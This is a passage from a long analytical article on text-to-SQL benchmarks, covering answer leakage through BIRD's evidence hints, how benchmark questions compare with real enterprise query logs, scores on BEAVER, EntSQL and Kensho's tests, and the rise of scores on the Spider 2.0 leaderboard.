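| CHESS with Qwen-Plus | Chen, Fu and colleagues | 47.8 | 62.1 | 14.4 |
| RSL-SQL with Qwen-Plus | Chen, Fu and colleagues | 52.0 | 64.7 | 12.7 |

Chen and Fu's team also tested DAIL-SQL, but the table omits it because its reported overall score without evidence is higher than its score at every difficulty level, which is impossible for an average. The evidence matters most for hard questions. Without it, RSL-SQL's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 61.4% on the simple questions and from 49.0% to 29.7% on the most challenging.

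Without the evidence, the human annotators lost as many points as GPT-4, although they knew BIRD's conventions better than outsiders. This suggests that some questions have no single clear answer unless the evidence is given. A low score without evidence can therefore mean either that a system lacks skill or that the questions lack information.

The hints have been available since the first leaderboard entries, so they have raised early scores as well as late ones, and this effect doesn't by itself explain the gains over time. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and RSL-SQL with GPT-4o, accuracy on the development set rose by about 24 points without the hints and 19 points with them. Corrections to the development set in 2023 probably account for a few points of each gain. Nan and colleagues list a later system, AskData with GPT-4o, at 65.9% without the hints. That is more than twice GPT-4's score without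 them, and the hints can't have produced that improvement.

Most of the gain without evidence came from the steps around the model. In Nan's tests, GPT-4o with a simple prompt and no evidence scored 32.1%, barely higher than GPT-4 in 2023. Nan and colleagues argue that such a model mainly lacks access to the values stored in the database, and that better reasoning can't make up for this. They also tested parts of the evidence separately and found that formulas helped only when the system also had the right values.

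### Documentation written in advance

BIRD's evidence is defensible because organisations do have data dictionaries that explain their columns and codes, and written definitions of terms such as "active customer". A new analyst would be allowed to read them, so a text-to-SQL system should be too. Removing every explanation would make the test closer to guesswork.

But a data dictionary is written for everyone who uses the database, before anyone has asked the question, so the reader has to work out which entries matter and how to turn them into a condition. Whoever wrote a BIRD evidence sentence had already done both. In the shop, a dictionary might define an active customer as one who has ordered in the past 90 days, and explain separately that refunded orders have the status `R`. A hint for the question "How many active customers do we have?" would combine the two and add `COUNT(DISTINCT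 customer_id)`.

BIRD has documentation of the first kind. Each database comes with description files that give full column names and explain some of the values. Yun and Lee argue that most evidence can be worked out from these files and the data. For example, one evidence sentence explains that a hematocrit level above the normal range means `HCT >= 52`, and the description file gives the normal range as between 29 and 52. In another database, the file explains that the Czech code `POPLATEK TYDNE` stands for weekly issuance. Usually, only the formulas for calculations have to come from elsewhere.

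Yun and Lee built SEED to see how far a program could get with this material. It works without the gold query, in three steps:

1. A language model picks out the words in the question that may refer to columns or values.
2. The program runs small queries to see where those values occur. If a question mentions "Fremont", for instance, it checks whether that is a county, a district or a city.
3. A language model reads the results, the schema and the description files, and writes an evidence sentence, using examples from BIRD's training set as a guide to the format.

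On the development set, SEED's sentences recovered 3.8 of the 11.3 points that RSL-SQL had lost, 1.6 of the 8.4 that CHESS had lost, and 16.2 of the 20.9 that DAIL-SQL had lost. CodeS-15B scored higher with SEED's sentences than with BIRD's own (56.8% compared with 55.4%), perhaps partly because some of BIRD's sentences are wrong.

The CodeS result needs some caution because CodeS is a small model, and SEED used the much stronger GPT-4o to read the database and write the sentences. RSL-SQL already used GPT-4o and gained much less, so its result is a better guide to what documentation adds for a capable system.

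Some systems also seem to expect hints in BIRD's style. The prompt for CHESS explains what kind of information the evidence contains and how to use it. Yun and Lee removed details about joining tables from another version of SEED's sentences to make them look more like BIRD's. The score for CHESS then rose by 1.4 points, while CodeS-15B's fell by 1.3. Each change amounts to about 20 questions, so the results only weakly suggest that developers had tuned CHESS to the format.

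Companion Agents tests a harder situation, in which nobody has documented the database. Its program scans the tables in advance and records how they link, which values are common and what each column probably means. When a question arrives, the program writes a hint from the relevant notes. These hints recovered 4.5 of the 12.7 points that RSL-SQL lost without the benchmark's hints, and 4.4 of the 14.4 that CHESS lost. Both recovered about a third of the loss, close to the share SEED recovered for RSL-SQL with GPT-4o.

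Two failures illustrate why the rest is hard to recover. One question asks for the ratio of schools in unified districts to schools in elementary districts in Orange County. The query needs the codes `DOC = 54` and `DOC = 52`, but the generated hint contained only an instruction to count the schools and compute a ratio. A list of codes would fix this. Another question asks for schools' "full communication address", and BIRD's evidence specifies that this includes the street, city, state and zip code. A user might well want all four, but the annotator chose those columns for that question, and an ordinary data dictionary is unlikely to record that choice.

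### Tables, sample values and past queries

Some test set-ups give systems other kinds of help. This help can be judged in the same way, by asking whether someone could have prepared it without knowing the answer.

Ground-truth tables fail this test because the system receives only the tables that the gold query uses, and nobody could compile that list without reading the query. Providing the list removes a large part of the task, since choosing the wrong tables or columns caused 41.6% of the 500 ChatGPT errors that Li and colleagues examined. An organisation could tell a system which tables its staff still update, but that list would be the same for every question.

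Sample values are usually legitimate, because a deployed system can look at the data itself unless privacy rules prevent it. Deng and colleagues found that access to the stored values raised RAT-SQL's score by 2.5 points on Spider's development set and 9.7 on Spider-Realistic. Knowing what a column contains adds little when the question already names the column. Providing sample values becomes value leakage only if someone uses the gold query to choose them, for example by always including the value it filters on.

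Solved examples from the same database are harder to classify. Many organisations keep a log of their analysts' past queries, which contain a good deal of undocumented knowledge. A log might show, for example, that finding draws in a football database requires comparing the two teams' goals, or that the "2016 season" is stored as `2015/2016`. *BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether systems can find and use such knowledge.

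Zhou's team used the gold queries in BIRD's development set, about 139 per database, as the log of past queries. A language model combined parts of several of these queries into a longer one, then wrote a question for it that left out some necessary details. A second step checked that the query ran and made sense, and three of the researchers reviewed the results. The benchmark has 1,393 tasks. On average, a task draws on 5.3 fragments of past queries, and labels record where each fragment occurs.

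The team ran OpenSearch-SQL, with Alibaba's Qwen3 as its model, under different conditions.

| Past queries supplied | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3 |
| Queries found by OpenSearch-SQL's original search method | 59.2 |
| Queries found by the team's own search method | 61.0 |
| The queries labelled as relevant | 67.3 |

The 6.7 points gained with the team's search method come from knowledge that existed before the question. The last row adds another 6.4 points, but it uses labels that the team derived from the answer, and those labels are hints in the same sense as BIRD's evidence. Even with them, the system got about a third of the tasks wrong.

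Retrieving too much can be a problem, as can retrieving too little. The team's method found 83% of the fragments that the tasks needed, but only 36% of what it returned was relevant. For one question about the strongest superheroes, it returned 14 past queries. Some kept every hero tied for the highest value, and others sorted the heroes and kept only one. The model copied the second pattern and left out the other tied heroes. An analyst reading the same log would have seen the same conflicting examples, but could have asked which was intended.

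Fine-tuned models did far worse on BIRD-History than on BIRD. OmniSQL-32B, for instance, scored 69.2% on BIRD's development set and 19.0% on BIRD-History. This 50-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because BIRD-History's queries are also more than three times as long on average. Comparing OpenSearch-SQL's results with one another is more reliable, since only the supplied history changes.

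The test still has weaknesses. The researchers built every task from the log, so the log always contains something useful, which a company's log would not. The log also consists of BIRD's gold queries, and any errors in them may have carried over to the new gold queries. On the other hand, Qwen3 may have been trained on those queries. In that case, it had already learned part of the log when the researchers supplied none of it, and the 6.7-point gain would understate what a private query log could add.

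## How benchmark questions compare with real query logs

A log from a working database is the most direct evidence of the mix of questions, query shapes and databases that a text-to-SQL system would face in that workplace. A benchmark with correct answers and no leaks can still be a poor guide if its mix is very different. Few companies publish their logs, because the queries and table names reveal how the business works. The log in BIRD-History consists of benchmark queries.

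### Early attempts

In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018), Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues studied query patterns in the datasets of the time. A pattern is a query with its specific values blanked out, such as a count of orders in some year. They showed that when the training and test sets shared patterns, a very simple system that only picks a pattern from training and fills in the blanks could compete with more elaborate ones. That system can't answer anything when the test patterns are all new, so the team proposed also testing systems on new patterns.

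*Falcon* (Luo, Guan and colleagues, 2025) identifies ATIS, on air travel, and GeoQuery, on US geography, as early datasets whose queries share patterns. Spider is split by database, which stops systems from reusing whole queries, but a pattern can still recur on different tables, and short queries allow few patterns.

Two datasets from 2021 were meant to be closer to real use. One is SEDE, which Hazoom, Malik and Bogin describe in *Text-to-SQL in the Wild*. It pairs about 12,000 SQL queries with the titles and descriptions that users gave them on a public site where anyone can query the data behind Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Strong systems did much worse on SEDE than on Spider. SEDE's questions come from people who wanted the answers, but those people could already write SQL. All the queries are also for one database, and the titles often omit details that the queries contain.

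Lee, Polozov and Richardson built KaggleDBQA from eight Kaggle databases and kept the original column names, whereas Spider's team had tidied theirs. In a more realistic test set-up, giving systems the databases' documentation raised accuracy by about 13 points, doubling it. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *ESQ-Bench* that KaggleDBQA's 272 questions are too few for reliable conclusions about particular kinds of question.

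### How BEAVER turns a log into questions

Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) used real query logs to build *BEAVER*, a benchmark they have since enlarged. It uses three private data warehouses, which are large databases that gather an organisation's records for analysis. One has 97 tables covering a university's courses, staff and buildings. Another has 366 tables and supports a research laboratory's computing cluster. The third has 349 tables and is used to manage a residential building.

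1. The organisations supplied one month of query logs and reports. The team kept complete queries that reflected real analysis, 254 in all.
2. Six graduate students and six database administrators wrote a question for each query. The question had to mention every condition in the SQL and leave no doubt about the expected result. At least two students and two administrators reviewed each one.
3. The annotators also recorded the steps to the answer: which tables to use, how they join, which columns the phrases in the question refer to, what specialist knowledge is needed and how to break the question into parts.
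4. To enlarge the benchmark, the team stripped names and values from the logged queries, which left 594 templates. GPT-5.2 filled these with randomly chosen tables and columns and combined them into longer queries. After expert checks, this added 8,874 questions.

About 97% of the current version is therefore synthetic. The shapes of the queries come from real work, but nobody needed the answers.

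### Measured differences

Some of the same researchers built BenchPress, a tool that helps annotators write questions for logged queries. Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues (2025), in *BenchPress*, compared queries for the university's warehouse, from an earlier version of BEAVER, with Spider, BIRD and FIBEN, a public benchmark about finance. They give each benchmark's figures as percentage differences from the warehouse. Converted into averages per query, these are:

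| Average per query | University warehouse | Spider | BIRD | FIBEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens (words, names and symbols) | 99.8 | 18.5 | 31.2 | 161.9 |
| SQL keywords | 15.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| Tables | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Columns | 11.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| Aggregations, such as sums and counts | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Levels of nesting | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Most Spider and BIRD queries have one level of nesting, which means they have no subquery. The widest gap is in aggregation, where a typical warehouse query has six to eight times as many operations as a Spider or BIRD query. FIBEN is closer to the warehouse on most measures and has longer queries, so a benchmark can contain long queries over several tables without being drawn from logs.

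The databases also differ in size and column naming. By this count, the university's warehouse has 99 tables averaging 15.6 columns each. Spider's databases average about five tables with 5.4 columns each, and FIBEN has 152 tables with 2.5. Only 45.9% of the warehouse's column names are unique, compared with 73% in Spider, 79% in BIRD and 59% in FIBEN, so a system is more likely to confuse columns with similar names there.

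The other database figures for BIRD in *BenchPress* are unreliable. They imply about 45 tables per database, but BIRD has about seven. They also imply 549,000 rows per table, but the BIRD paper gives that figure for a whole database. With about seven tables per database, BIRD would average under 80,000 rows per table, fewer than the warehouse's 128,000. Chen and colleagues give better figures: 6.8 tables and 72.5 columns per database in BIRD, and 101.5 tables and 869.4 columns in BEAVER.

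Several other companies and researchers report similar query sizes.

- At the financial data company Kensho, Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Production*, counted averages of 6.0 and 5.2 joins (links between tables) per query in two test sets drawn from six months of production queries.
- Gwimm and Eisenach (2026), in *Beyond the Harness*, found that 5,176 production queries at a large online retailer used about five source tables and seven intermediate steps on average.
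- Eckmann cites an average of 4.01 joins per question on real databases, against about 0.5 in Spider and one in BIRD. Only 60 of Spider's 7,000 training queries and 74 of BIRD's need four or more.

These figures agree well, but none comes from a random sample of a query log. Sehanobish's team removed duplicates and balanced the mix of questions, and the BEAVER team kept queries that reflected analysis, so short, routine lookups are probably more common in actual use than in these collections.

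The current version of BEAVER is further from the logs in query length. Its queries average 316.7 tokens, about three times the average for the university's warehouse in *BenchPress*. Differences in how the two papers count tokens explain little of this gap, because their averages for Spider and BIRD differ by only about a fifth. Only 254 of BEAVER's 9,128 queries come from logs, so its average mostly describes the synthetic ones.

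### Names, codes and SQL dialects

Real databases are also harder to read. One BEAVER question asks about rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms contains no building names, so a system has to find the building's key, 32, in another table. To find the classes held in a room, it has to match the columns `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` and `MEET_PLACE`, although the schema declares no link between them.

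Abbreviated names alone seem to do limited damage. *EGREFINE* (2026) tests three systems on Spider databases with shortened column names and reports losses of 1.9 to 4.2 points. Numeric codes are a bigger problem. Kensho's databases store ideas such as "annual" or "revenue" as numbers, which a system has to look up in separate reference tables. Sehanobish and colleagues found a wrong code in 64% to 96% of the failed queries, depending on the system. More than 99% of the queries ran without error, so a user would have had no warning.

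Spider and BIRD's main questions use SQLite, a small free database program, while many companies use Oracle, Snowflake or other databases with their own versions of SQL. Oracle rejects the `LIMIT` clause that SQLite queries use to keep the top rows, and it treats empty text as a missing value. Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Oracle databases and found that wrong results were more common than rejected SQL. With a description of the schema in the prompt, 170 of its 243 failures were queries that ran but returned the wrong rows, and 43 were queries Oracle refused to run.

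### Questions written after the answers

Query logs record SQL but not the questions that prompted it, so BEAVER's annotators had to write the questions by working backwards from the SQL. This biases the benchmark in several ways.

Writing questions from existing queries makes their wording unusually complete. A manager might ask how the engineering courses are doing, but a BEAVER question has to spell out every condition in the query. This removes much of the interpretation that a real system would have to do. BenchPress may strengthen the effect, because a language model drafts four versions of each question for an annotator to choose from or edit. A question that one model derived from a query may be easier for another model to turn back into that query.

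The log also covers only people who could write SQL or had someone who could. It omits the unanswered questions of staff who cannot write SQL, who are the main intended users of text-to-SQL systems.

In other respects, working backwards makes the test harder than real use. A long query may do several jobs at once, and the question written from it has to ask for all of them. Chen and colleagues' running example asks for the range, variance and standard deviation of course units in the ten largest departments of one school, together with large rooms in the Stata building and the courses taught there. A person would more likely ask two or three separate questions, but a system that gets one part of the combined question wrong scores zero for all of it.

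For *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026) gave 80 participants broad questions to answer using a database and collected the 887 requests they wrote to compare them with benchmark wording. For *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) took staff questions from a company's question-and-answer logs, and experts then wrote the SQL.

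### Scores on enterprise tests

EntSQL has 1,066 questions in Chinese and English about finance, treasury, staff and other business matters. Of these, 96% depend on company rules that are in neither the question nor the schema, such as how the company defines a measure or when its financial year starts. Each question therefore comes with a document of several thousand tokens describing the business context. The gold queries average 389 tokens. Liao's team deliberately kept complex analytical questions, so EntSQL is probably harder than the log it came from.

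Falcon, by Luo's team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, consists mostly of questions in Chinese about 28 Kaggle databases, with about a hundred more modelled on the company's real queries. It uses the SQL dialects of MaxCompute and Hive, two systems for very large datasets. For ESQ-Bench, Mishra and colleagues invented six Oracle databases with 465 tables in total and wrote 550 questions about them, using no logged queries. Its easiest tier uses ten-table databases, and its hardest uses databases of about 170 tables with abbreviated names and few declared links.

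| Test | Source of the questions | Best published system | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER, current version | Logged queries and synthetic ones based on them | ReFoRCE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4 |
| EntSQL, with documents | Staff questions | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Falcon | Annotators and imitated company queries | DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 |
| Kensho, two sets | Production queries | ReFoRCE and CHESS with Claude 4.5 Opus | 46.6 and 49.6 |
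| ESQ-Bench | Researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 |

ReFoRCE is an agent that explores the database, writes several queries and votes among them. With GPT-5.2 it scored 10.8% on BEAVER. Chen and colleagues report that it had reached 62.9% on Spider 2.0. BEAVER's 254 logged queries were no easier than its synthetic ones. Averaged over seven language models, ReFoRCE scored 8.2% on the logged queries and 9.5% on the synthetic ones.

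The ESQ-Bench figure counts queries that failed to run as wrong. Mishra's team also reports accuracy for only the queries that ran, which is higher but can mislead. By that measure, GPT-4o scored 77.8% on the hardest tier without a description of the schema and 57.2% with one, because only about half of its queries ran without the description, and those were probably the easier ones. Over all the questions in that tier, it scored 40.1% without the description and 50.7% with it.

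Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 87.4% on the easiest tier to 55.1% on the hardest. On Falcon, accuracy was 61% for questions about one table, 50% for two or three tables and 21% for four or more. The Falcon breakdown is only a rough guide, because its average of 53.75% is higher than the best model's score on the full set. Still, accuracy fell steeply on both tests as problems got larger.

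### Changing the mix of questions

If a benchmark has too many easy questions, one remedy is to recalculate its score for a more realistic mix. Suppose that questions fall into types, that type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of real use, and that the system answers a share $a_k$ of that type correctly. Its expected accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

Alibaba's test of RSL-SQL on BIRD gives accuracies of 71.7% on simple questions, 55.6% on moderate ones and 49.0% on challenging ones. About 60% of BIRD's development questions are simple, 30% moderate and 10% challenging, so

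$$0.6 \times 71.7 + 0.3 \times 55.6 + 0.1 \times 49.0 \approx 64.6\%$$

which matches the 64.7% that the system actually scored. For a team of analysts who mostly ask challenging questions, the proportions might be the reverse:

$$0.1 \times 71.7 + 0.3 \times 55.6 + 0.6 \times 49.0 \approx 53.3\%$$

The system is the same, but its score is 11 points lower. Without BIRD's evidence sentences, the second mix would give about 36%.

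The new estimate is less precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 58%, because it now depends mostly on about 150 challenging questions. Estimates for rarer types of query are even less precise. If queries with four or more joins are as uncommon in BIRD's development set as in its training set, the development set has only about a dozen, too few to estimate how well a system would do at a company where half the queries have that many joins.

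*A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (Abedini, 2026) applies this idea to a real log. SQLyzr sorts nearly 21,000 questions from Spider, BIRD and BEAVER into 36 types by the structure of their SQL. It then selects a subset with the same mix of types as SQLShare, a public collection of queries that people wrote on their own data. Users can substitute the mix from their own organisation.

A more basic limit of reweighting is that no mix of BIRD's three question types can take RSL-SQL below 49.0%, its lowest score on any of them. The scores on BEAVER and EntSQL are far lower. These tests use different systems, but changing the proportions of BIRD's questions clearly can't produce such low scores. BIRD's challenging questions differ from a company's, and some kinds are missing from BIRD, such as questions that depend on an undocumented link between two tables.

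If a share $u$ of real questions is of kinds the benchmark lacks, the formula becomes

$$A = (1-u)\sum_k w_k a_k + u\,a_{\text{new}}$$

and the benchmark contains no information about $a_{\text{new}}$. With the 53.3% above and $u$ at 40%, true accuracy could be anywhere from 32% to 72%. Only new questions of the missing kinds can narrow that range.

### Missing documentation, flawed items or weak SQL

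A system can score low on an enterprise test without writing poor SQL. It may lack information that any newcomer would need, or the test may have faults. EntSQL offers the best evidence for telling these causes apart, because Liao's team also asked human experts to answer 212 of the questions.

| Information supplied | Experts (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 33.5 | 6.1 |
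| Question, schema and long document | 46.2 | 14.6 |
| Question, schema and short notes on the rules | 84.0 | 20.3 |

Without notes or documents, the experts got two-thirds of the questions wrong, so missing knowledge is a large part of the difficulty for anyone. With the notes, they scored 84.0%, which limits how many items can be badly flawed. If flawed items caused all the remaining errors, 16% of the items would be flawed, but the experts presumably made some mistakes of their own, which would make the share lower.

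With the long documents, the fairest comparison for Claude Code's 14.6% is the experts' 46.2%, not 100%. The experts fell about 54 points short of 100%, and Claude Code fell about 32 points further. The notes raised the experts' score by 38 points but Claude Code's by only six. The agent had the relevant rules and still failed to apply them in most cases. Documentation alone would not have fixed this weakness in writing queries for complicated business rules.

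The notes came from the same annotation work as the gold queries, so they probably leak part of the answer, as BIRD's evidence does. The 84.0% therefore probably overstates what staff with good documentation would achieve. The agent had the same help, which makes its 20.3% look worse. The scoring may explain some of the failures in both results. One sample question asks for a comparison of two years' revenue growth for the top ten products and an analysis of "how each cost item changed". Several different tables would be reasonable answers, but only one matches the gold result.

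On BEAVER, Chen and colleagues gave systems the recorded steps to each answer, including the right tables, joins, columns and specialist facts. Even with these hints, which are the strongest form of schema and value leakage, ReFoRCE with GPT-5.2 got only 30.1% of queries right, up from 10.8% without them. The team examined 275 wrong queries from systems that had the hints. The main fault was in the structure for 47% of them, such as grouping rows at the wrong level or using the wrong statistical function. It was wrong tables, columns or joins for 35%, and wrong or missing conditions for 18%.

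Part of the reason is that a query scores only if every part is right, and a long query has many parts. Suppose a system makes each necessary choice correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will then get a query with five choices right 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and one with 20 choices right only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). The same skill could therefore produce a respectable score on BIRD and a very low one on BEAVER. To get 59% on the longer queries, the system would have to make each choice correctly about 97% of the time. The low score still matters to a user who needs the whole query to be right, but it doesn't mean that the system has lost the skills it showed on BIRD.

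Flawed questions are harder to rule out on BEAVER than on EntSQL because BEAVER's team reports no human score. Wenz and colleagues mention that several queries can often answer the same question in the university's warehouse, because some tables repeat or summarise the data in others. If the copies differ slightly, a sensible query can fail. Some of the 275 errors were rounding differences that few users would notice, caused by an unnecessary number conversion. In *EGREFINE*, none of three systems answered more than seven of 88 BEAVER questions correctly, which could mean that the questions are very hard or that some have no fair answer. Faults in Spider 2.0 itself caused most of the failures examined in Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope*.

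Kensho's test shows how much a system can gain from an organisation's own knowledge. With little help beyond the numeric identifiers of the companies in the question, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 12.7% on questions about company finances and 15.9% on questions about transactions. With three solved examples per question, it scored 38.0% and 42.8%. Kensho's own system uses the same model, but it looks up the codes first and follows instructions and examples from Kensho's specialists. It scored 68.8% and 65.2%. The specialists need about a week to prepare this material for a moderately complex database and two to three weeks for a complex one.

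Sehanobish's team designed the system for these databases, and the seven published systems it beat had no step for looking up the codes, so the comparison is weak evidence about which system is better in general. But the model was the same throughout, so roughly 50 points of difference came from information and preparation rather than better general skill at SQL.

### Signs that the gap is closing

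Some of the progress on public benchmarks carries over to enterprise-style tests. On Falcon, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23.4%, and its successor GPT-4.1 scored 40.2%. On ESQ-Bench, when both models had a description of the schema, GPT-4o from 2024 scored 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026 scored 64.9%. The gain on the hardest tier was about four points, or ten questions, which could be chance.

Better use of past queries may help further. Gwimm and Eisenach, at Amazon, had a language model condense the company's past queries into a short reference card for each table, and tuned the procedure to produce better SQL. On 102 queries that they could run, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, a gain of eight queries. On 300 BEAVER questions, a set-up with both cards and past queries scored 9.0% and a simpler one scored 6.3%, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Less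 information was available for the BEAVER cards because the benchmark doesn't record how often people ran each query.

Two larger improvements are weaker evidence. The system in *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) learns a database's structure from its query log. On BEAVER, 95.7% of the system's queries ran, compared with 60.8% for ordinary retrieval, but Kensho's results show that whether a query runs is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. The agent in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) answered 89% to 94% of questions correctly, depending on difficulty, but its developers had generated all 900 questions with their own software.

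Scores on BEAVER have changed little. In November 2026, *NIFT-SQL* (2026) still reported 10.8%, with GPT-5.2, as the leading result on the current version. But the models in these tests are no longer the strongest. EntSQL's models date from the first half of 2026, and BEAVER's published scores mostly come from older ones. On either benchmark, these papers did not test Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 97.4% of the clearly worded questions on LuthorSQL's new databases.

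## What the rise on the Spider 2.0 leaderboard shows

Scores on BEAVER and EntSQL are still low. Spider 2.0 is also modelled on company work, but its top score rose from about 24% in November 2024 to over 90% by May 2026. The benchmark's questions and gold results are public, so outsiders can look into where the gains came from.

### A benchmark made from tutorials

Eight researchers built Spider 2.0 from existing SQL. They collected 1,021 complex queries from tutorials and forums, for databases that had more than 200 columns or nested data (a whole list or record in one column). They kept 547 queries that were longer than 50 tokens and came from real projects or tutorials. The originals were online and might have been in language models' training data, so the team altered them. It made small changes to 84.2%, such as a different filter or answer format, and larger changes to 42%, such as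 merging two queries. The annotators then wrote questions to fit the SQL, as BEAVER's annotators did. At least three people reviewed each item. XLANG Lab reports that the first reviewers found errors in 45% of the items, that the second reviewers found errors in 5%, and that the team corrected them all.

The Lite track has 547 questions, of which 214 run on BigQuery, 198 on Snowflake and 135 on SQLite. The Snow track runs all 547 on Snowflake. The Snow databases average 812 columns and their gold queries average 162 tokens, compared with 54 columns and 31 tokens in BIRD. A third track, which replaced the original set of 632 tasks in May 2025, has 68 tasks that use dbt, a tool for building tables from a project of SQL files.

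On that original set, o1-preview solved 17.1% of the tasks and GPT-4o 10.1%, according to the lab's website. The paper gives 21.4% and 12.3%, presumably from a later version of the tasks. The website compares GPT-4o's 10.1% with 86.6% on the first Spider. But the paper attributes that 86.6% to DAIL-SQL, which adds its own prompting method to GPT-4o, so the two scores come from different systems as well as different benchmarks.

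Scoring also differs from BIRD's. The evaluation program compares a system's output with one or more accepted results. Many questions don't specify which columns to return, so the program checks only the essential columns and ignores any extras.

### Why the older agents scored near zero

XLANG Lab tested four systems that had done well on Spider and BIRD, along with its own Spider-Agent, which lets a model explore a database and run queries before answering. All the systems in the table except CodeS-15B used GPT-4o. The scores are execution accuracy in percent.

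| System | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Lite | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 85.3 | 55.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DAIL-SQL | 86.6 | 57.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| CHESS | 87.2 | 66.7 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| CodeS-15B | 85.4 | 59.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Spider-Agent | – | – | 13.2 | 13.0 |

The change of dialect explains only part of the drop in scores. DAIL-SQL answered 31 questions (5.7%) correctly on the Lite track. Even if all 31 were among the 135 SQLite questions, it would have got only 23% of those right, far below its 57.4% on BIRD, which also uses SQLite. With every question moved to Snowflake, DAIL-SQL got 19 fewer right and CHESS 14 fewer. Spider-Agent got only one fewer, probably because it could run its queries and fix the ones Snowflake rejected.

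XLANG Lab also gave DAIL-SQL the documentation for the functions each question needed. With GPT-4o, DAIL-SQL solved one more question. With o1-preview, its score fell from 12.6% to 9.5% in the published figures, although the paper's text describes a slight improvement. In a sample of 300 agent failures, misused dialect functions accounted for 10.3%, wrong tables or columns for 27.6% and badly planned multi-step queries for 17.7%.

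The length of the schema is probably a bigger obstacle for systems that expect it in the prompt. XLANG Lab cut off the beginning of any input that was too long for the model, which could remove tables that the query needed. One Google Analytics database has a separate table for every day of a year. Hao AI Lab, which developed ReFoRCE with Snowflake, reports that the descriptions of those tables total more than 50 MB. ReFoRCE keeps one description for each group of similarly named tables, which brings the total below 100 KB.

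Wizwand's *Text-to-SQL on Spider2-Snow 80-case*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a 2026 test of nine set-ups that all use the same small model, Qwen3.6-27B. Given the correct schema for each question, the model scored 42.5%. The other eight set-ups, which had to find the tables and columns themselves, scored between 31.3% and 43.8%. The width of the schema is therefore a secondary problem for this model, which failed more than half of the questions even when given the correct schema.

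The near-zero scores in 2024 therefore understate what the older systems could do, since some of their failures came from inputs they could not handle. But GPT-4o got only 13% right in an agent made for these databases, so most of the difficulty was in the questions.

### From 24% to 90%

| Date | System | Snow score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Spider-Agent with o1-preview | 23.58 |
| Jan 2025 | ReFoRCE with o1-preview | 31.26 |
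| Oct 2025 | RelationalAI's system with Qwen3 | 64.35 |
| By May 2026 | Native mini | 90.31 |

A system from AT&T and RelationalAI was second in 2026 with 86.28%, and ByteDance's was third with 84.10%. XLANG Lab's ranking lists a paper for only three systems, the best of them at 63.80%, so it gives little information about how the higher-scoring systems work. ABNewswire's *Genloop Ranks #1 Globally on Spider2 Benchmark, Achieving Industry-Leading 96.7% Score* (2026), a press release Genloop put out at the end of March, reports a still higher score, but the ranking with Native mini in first place doesn't include it.

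The test changed while scores were rising. In July 2025 XLANG Lab reworded questions on the Snow track to remove ambiguities, and in October 2025 it repaired the evaluation software and updated the scores it considered affected. Its website dates the repair to October 2024, but lists it above news from May 2025. The date is October 2025 on the lab's GitHub page and according to Jin and colleagues, so the website's year is almost certainly a misprint.

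All ten Snow scores that Hao AI Lab listed in April 2025 are unchanged in the 2026 ranking. The early systems therefore seem to have been scored on the older wording of the questions, while later systems answered clearer versions. The clearer wording must explain some of the rise, but measuring how much would require running an early system on the current questions.

### Better models and better agents

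The leaderboard includes several models that developers have tried inside more than one agent.

| Model | In Spider-Agent (%) | In other agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78 | 38.03 (ReFoRCE) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55 | 54.84 (AutoLink), 63.80 (DSR-SQL) |
| o1-preview | 23.58 | 31.26 (ReFoRCE) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78 | 38.39 (Chat2DB-Agent), 61.43 (WindAgent) |

The agent clearly makes a large difference, and so does the model. ReFoRCE scored 31.26% with o1-preview and 62.89% with OpenAI's newer o3. These comparisons are rough, because the later entries may have been tested on the reworded questions, and because even entries that list the same agent and model can score differently. Spider-Agent with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears twice, at 15.54% and at 19.01%, the latter in a submission from Amazon's cloud business.

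The agents' scores are much closer together in Wizwand's figures, where all nine set-ups fall within 13 points. DSR-SQL, which ranks highest on the leaderboard of the three systems with a paper, came last with 31.3%, and ReFoRCE scored 36.3%. The order means little, because the standard error on 80 questions is about five points. An agent's lead on the leaderboard may therefore depend a good deal on which model its developers chose and how long they spent adjusting the agent and the model to each other.

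Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* ranks models without naming any agents, so it gives some idea of how far models get with less help. Interfaze sells its own model and ranks it first, at 52.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 50.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 46.7% and GPT-5.4 Mini 26.7%. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15.5% on the same track using Spider-Agent. Claude Sonnet's score has therefore risen 35 points, although the newer models may have been trained on the published answers.

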